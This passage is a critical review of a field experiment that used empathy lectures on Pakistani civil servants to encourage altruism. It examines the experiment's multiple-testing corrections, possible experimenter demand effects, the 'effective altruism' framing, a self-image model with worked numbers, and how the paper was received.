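The officials played twelve games, and the authors compared three lectures with the placebo in each, which makes 36 tests. If none of the lectures had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84 percent.

The tests are not independent, because the same people played every game and all three lectures share one placebo group. Even so, chance would still produce about two false positives on average.

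The authors use two corrections. Sharpened *q*-values limit the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant. Familywise *p*-values are stricter and limit the chance of even one false positive. The 2024 results for the utility lecture are:

| Outcome | Uncorrected *p* | Sharpened *q* | Familywise *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.144 |
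| Gift to UNICEF | 0.015 | 0.126 | 0.225 |
| Cooperation game | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.144 |
| Coordination game | 0.040 | 0.300 | 0.366 |
| Appointment to give blood | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.145 |

No result passes the familywise test, even at the 10 percent level, and three pass the less strict test only at that level. The authors nevertheless write that their findings are robust to multiple testing. The 2022 figures gave this claim more support, with a familywise *p*-value of 0.004 for the dictator game, but they cannot have been properly corrected for 36 tests. Several were lower than the uncorrected values, and a correction of this kind should never lower a *p*-value.

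The strict correction may be too harsh because it covers games that the authors included only to rule out other explanations, as well as two lectures that had no detectable effect. If the family included only the two giving games and three lectures, the simplest correction would multiply each *p*-value by six, giving 0.024 for the dictator game and 0.09 for UNICEF. But the authors did not name such a family in advance, so a reader has to choose one after seeing the results.

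The correction table is also incomplete. It omits most of the field measures, all the assessments, and the dice game, so the honesty result has no corrected *p*-value. The 49-point effect on orphanage visits would remain statistically significant after almost any correction, but the 22-point effect from 2022 would not after a correction for 36 tests.

"Altruism in Governance" also reports results from 1,000 random reshuffles of the group assignments. For each of the six outcomes reported, at most 1.5 percent of the reshuffles produced an effect as large as the actual one. The 2024 version counts only effects in the expected direction, but doubling the percentages to allow for both directions still gives at most 3 percent. Each result, taken alone, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the reshuffling does not adjust for the number of tests.

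The overall pattern is harder to dismiss than any single *p*-value. The significant results are concentrated in one of the three lectures, and they include behavior observed months apart. But they all come from the same 53 people in the utility group. If chance had put unusually generous officials in that group, every test would have been skewed in the same direction. The baseline data show little sign of this. About 53 percent of the utility group had given blood before, compared with 45 percent of the placebo group, and the two groups had identical average scores on the psychological assessment. The malleability group had the most past donors, at 59 percent, and showed no effect.

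### Were the officials trying to please?

Officials who had just heard that empathy was good for their careers may have behaved generously because they thought they were expected to. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. It is most likely to have affected the games, because the officials played them in a live session that the Academy supervised, right after a lecture on emotional intelligence.

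Mehmood and colleagues offer three replies. One is that the utility group made more pledges to donate blood only when the caller named the official's own blood type, whereas people eager to please should have agreed to any request. The calls seem a fairly good test, because they came two months later from a blood bank's volunteers. But it is harder to refuse a request for your own blood type, so an official who wanted to look good might also respond more to it. The contrast between the two requests is also uncertain, given the wide intervals.

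"Altruism in Governance" also points out that the malleability lecture promoted empathy without changing behavior. The joint lecture supports the paper's argument better. It ended with the same appeal to duty and performance as the utility lecture. If that message had merely told officials how to behave, the joint group should have behaved the same way as the utility group, but in the games it did not. This is the strongest of the replies, although the joint lecture spent less time on the message and may have made it less memorable.

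The last reply is that the Academy ran the assessments separately from the researchers. This makes it less likely that officials were trying to please the economists, but the Academy had also sent out the lectures, and officials cared about its grades. An official could have learned from the utility lecture what kind of answer the Academy liked. The soft-skills test covered subjects close to the lecture, so higher scores could reflect better recall of approved ideas. The field-trip evidence has a similar weakness because the Academy kept the records, although a week of teaching is a lot of work just to make a good impression.

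In 2022, the authors listed the policy letters first among their replies. They also cited the social media posts and the guessing game, in which wanting to please does not help a player win. The 2024 paper omits all three, so its defense is weaker than the one in 2022.

"Altruism in Governance" describes its results as a first-wave finding, a term from the economist John List, and says that others need to replicate the experiment before anyone applies the effect sizes elsewhere. A useful replication would have to be much larger. To detect an effect on altruism half the size of the published one with 80 percent power, researchers would need about 230 officials in each group. Even if they tested only the utility and placebo lectures, they would need more than two years of recruits to Pakistan's civil service.

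## Whether the training taught altruism, and how the paper was received

The only lecture that changed behavior told officials that an empathetic attitude "is in your best interest". That is a strange way to teach altruism, which usually means helping others for their sake rather than one's own. If the officials gave more because they expected to gain from it, the training may have changed their behavior without making them more altruistic.

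### Self-interest and effective altruism

The 2022 paper's title presents the training as effective altruism. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom the authors cite, defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then trying to do it. This good is impartial, so a benefit to yourself counts for no more than the same benefit to a stranger. Singer's book on the subject is similarly titled *The Most Good You Can Do*. Hear This Idea's podcast guide *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism*, which refers readers to MacAskill's definition, describes the practical side as giving significant time, money or other resources.

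An effective altruist need not sacrifice anything and may well enjoy helping. The 2022 definition by Mehmood and colleagues explicitly includes your own welfare, but only as one person's among many. In the utility lecture, however, the benefit to the official is the main reason to care about anyone else.

The authors called this lecture "utilitarian", which may have encouraged the confusion. In ethics, utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The lecturer used utility in a more everyday sense, arguing that empathy is useful to the person who has it. He or she never compared charities or policies by how much good they do, and mostly asked officials to consider colleagues, subordinates and the citizens they serve.

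Matthew Lindauer and five coauthors, including Singer, tested Singer's ideas more directly in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). Their rational appeal used Singer's argument that ignoring distant people in extreme poverty is like walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. It increased donations, although it promised donors nothing in return. Mehmood and colleagues present their experiment as taking this work into the field, but their argument was mostly about personal benefit instead of duty.

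*Impacts of Effective Altruism on Donor Behaviour*, another randomized online experiment, tested whether information about effective altruism turns donors away from political and institutional causes, as some critics fear. It found no effect on donations to advocacy organizations. Both online studies are better evidence than the Academy's experiment about teaching effective altruism, because their participants actually encountered its ideas.

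Mehmood and colleagues themselves largely dropped the label "effective altruism". In 2022 they wrote that their work "teaches Peter Singer's effective altruism in the field". In the matching sentence of the 2024 paper, they write that it teaches "the utility of empathy", which describes the lecture much better. They still argue in 2024 that the blood bank results show "effective altruism, not just altruism".

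### Useful, or hard to refuse?

That argument relies on the utility group's stronger response to calls that named the official's own blood type. The bank was short of every type, so a donation would have been equally useful after either call. A wish to be useful could still explain the stronger response, since someone who hears only that "blood is urgently needed" may wonder whether the bank needs theirs. But naming the type also made the request more personal.

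If the personal request were simply harder to refuse, it should have raised the placebo group's pledges too. In the 2024 estimates, naming the blood type lowered them by about 7 percentage points, which favors the paper's explanation, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a rise of about 20 points. The utility lecture may also have made officials more responsive to personal requests, since it stressed how much other people value empathy. To separate the two explanations, callers could name the official's blood type every time and vary only how badly the blood bank needed it.

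Caring whether a gift is useful is also only a small part of effective altruism. The harder part is choosing the most useful gift, and none of the experiment's measures offered that choice. The charity game did not let officials choose between a more and a less effective charity. On the field trip, an effective altruist might reasonably have skipped the orphanage, because a talk on a government program could help an official serve far more people than a single visit would.

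### Career motives

If the officials resembled those in the pilot survey, most had joined for perks and power, so the lecture's promise of success may have appealed to them. They also had reason to impress the Academy. According to Mehmood and colleagues, attendance at its activities became part of an official's permanent record, and the teamwork assessment affected promotions and transfers.

Ambition explains the assessment results better than the responses to the blood bank's calls, because the volunteers who called had no influence over anyone's career. The field trip choices fall somewhere in between. The Academy could see who chose the orphanage, but an ambitious newcomer might have found the alternative, a talk by a senior official, more useful.

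The survey of traits also gives little support to the idea that the lecture made officials more competitive. On a four-point scale, the utility group rated competition 0.56 points less important than the placebo group did. The lecturer's argument that cutthroat behavior is not advantageous may have persuaded them. But the joint group's rating was 0.94 points below the placebo group's, and its behavior did not detectably change, so a lower opinion of competition can't by itself explain why the utility group gave more.

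The lecturer promised rewards besides a better career. According to the script, empathetic people are happier and have more fulfilling social lives. An official who believed this could have agreed to give blood for the satisfaction of it, even with nobody from the Academy watching.

Whether the training taught altruism depends on the definition. In the dictator game, any gift counts as altruism, whatever the reason for it. On a stricter definition, the giver must care about the other person's welfare for its own sake. The experiment measured behavior much more thoroughly than motives, so it can support a claim about altruism only in the first sense.

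### The model of self-image

"Altruism in Governance" uses a model of self-image to explain why only one lecture worked, and this explanation also bears on motives. In the model, the promise of a reward can work against the wish to look kind. If helping brings a large reward, a kind act is weaker evidence of a kind character, because a selfish person might have done the same.

In the 2024 paper, Mehmood and colleagues give a fuller version of the model than they did in 2022. A person chooses an amount of prosocial action *a* to maximize

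(*v_a* + *v_y* *y*)*a* − *ka*²/2 + *μE*(*v_a* | *a*, *y*)

where

- *v_a* is the person's inner motive to help
- *y* is the outside reward for helping, and *v_y* is the weight the person puts on it
- *k* sets how quickly the cost of helping rises
- *E*(*v_a* | *a*, *y*) is the inner motive that an observer would infer from the act, and *μ* is how much the person cares about that impression.

The manuscript gives the cost as *ka*², but its solution requires *ka*²/2.

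A person keeps helping until a little more would cost as much as it brings. The extra cost is *ka*. The extra benefit is *v_a* + *v_y* *y*, plus the improvement in image. An observer sees the act but not the motive, and so has to guess how much of it came from kindness. If the two motives vary independently from person to person and follow normal distributions, the observer credits kindness with a share 1/(1 + *θ*²*y*²) of any extra effort. Here *θ* measures how much people differ in their taste for reward compared with how much they differ in kindness. A higher *θ* makes the act a noisier signal of character. Setting the extra cost equal to the extra benefit gives

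*a* = (*v_a* + *v_y* *y*)/*k* + *μ*/(1 + *θ*²*y*²).

The authors suggest that the utility lecture raises *y* and the malleability lecture raises *θ*. To illustrate the effects with invented values, let *k* = *μ* = 1, *v_a* = 0.2 and *v_y* = 0.5.

| Lecture | *y* | *θ* | Inner motive and reward | Image | Action *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Utility | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
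| Malleability | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Joint | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The utility lecture raises action by 0.5 through the reward and lowers it by 0.3 through image, for a net rise of 0.2. If interest in the reward were weaker, with *v_y* at 0.2, the same lecture would lower action from 1.2 to 1.1. The authors acknowledge that the model's predictions are ambiguous, because a lecture could affect more than one of these quantities.

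If the malleability lecture does raise *θ*, however, the model's one firm prediction is that prosocial action should fall. The results do not clearly show this. The malleability group gave about 2 percentage points less than the placebo group in the dictator game, but it was about 1 point more likely to agree to give blood and 3 points more likely to volunteer to teach, and it visited orphanages at almost the same rate. None of these differences is statistically significant.

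The joint lecture is harder to explain. In the example, the malleability message lowers action by 0.3 on its own, which cancels the benefit of the utility message. The experiment found no comparable drop. In the cooperation game, the utility lecture raised the amount passed by about 14 points, while the joint lecture lowered it by about 1. If the effects of the two messages added together, the malleability message would have to lower the amount by about 15 points. On its own, it lowered the amount by 4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends only to a fall of about 12.

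The effects of the two messages need not add together, and other numbers fit the results better. Suppose that *v_y* is 0.25 and the malleability message raises *θ* from 0.1 to 0.3, with everything else as before. Action is then 1.44 after the placebo lecture, 1.66 after the utility lecture, 1.37 after the malleability lecture and 1.44 after the joint lecture. The malleability message reduces action only slightly on its own, but more when combined with the promise of a reward, because a larger reward magnifies the effect of the noise. This resembles the experiment's results, but only because the numbers were chosen to match them. The experiment did not measure *θ*, so we don't know whether its real values were close to these.

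In 2022 the authors suggested instead that the malleability lecture lowered *μ*, the concern for image. Either change shrinks the image term, so the officials' choices alone can't show which occurred, if either did. Researchers could test the 2024 account by asking people how much a single kind act reveals about someone's character.

The available survey evidence weakened between the two versions. Mehmood and colleagues still write in the 2024 version that the malleability group rated prosociality as less important. But in that version's table, which covers about 205 officials, none of the group's ratings is significantly lower than the placebo group's, even at the 10 percent level.

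A simpler possibility is that the malleability lecture did not work, since knowing that you could become more empathetic gives you no particular reason to do so. This would explain the malleability group's results without any change in image, but not why the joint lecture failed. That lecture may have failed because it covered the benefits of empathy more briefly.

The authors' model, if right, undercuts the claim that the officials became more altruistic in the stricter sense. The authors identify the outside reward as the main reason the utility lecture worked. In their model, this means officials helped more because they expected more in return, while their inner motive stayed the same. In 2022 the authors also suggested that the lecture might have strengthened the inner motive, but they had no measure that could separate this effect from that of the outside reward.

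### Prize, presentations and later discussion

The paper attracted interest from economists and effective altruists before a journal published it. When Mehmood presented it at the 2021 NBER development meeting, NES reported the authors' conclusion that effective altruism might help guide policies for cohesion in societies facing corruption, conflict and violence. Naseer lists a presentation at the American Political Science Association's meeting in Seattle that autumn. In September 2022, Mehmood gave a seminar on the paper to HCEA, an effective altruism group at Harvard.

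The paper was also one of three runners-up for best overall paper in the 2022 Prizes in Global Priorities Research, which the Global Priorities Institute awarded with the Forethought Foundation. Runners-up received £1,000. The institute says the prizes cover research that matters to people trying to promote "the impartial good", but its announcement doesn't include reasons for choosing individual papers. IAST, Chen's institute in Toulouse, congratulated him on the prize without mentioning that he was a runner-up. Naseer also lists it only as the 2022 prize, under another title for the paper, "Training Altruism Effectively".

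The judges made their choice before either of the 2022 working papers appeared. UCLouvain's *Prof. David de la Croix and Prof. Matthias Doepke awarded the runner-up* (2022), a notice about another of the runners-up, is dated 26 April, about three months before the July version. Little can therefore be inferred from the award about the evidence in the published paper.

Independent discussion of the paper seems sparse. In their notices, the authors' institutions and the prize organizers announce the work or summarize its findings without examining the evidence. Naseer's list of projects includes a study of why elite bureaucrats join public service and another experiment with Pakistani civil servants, neither described as a replication.
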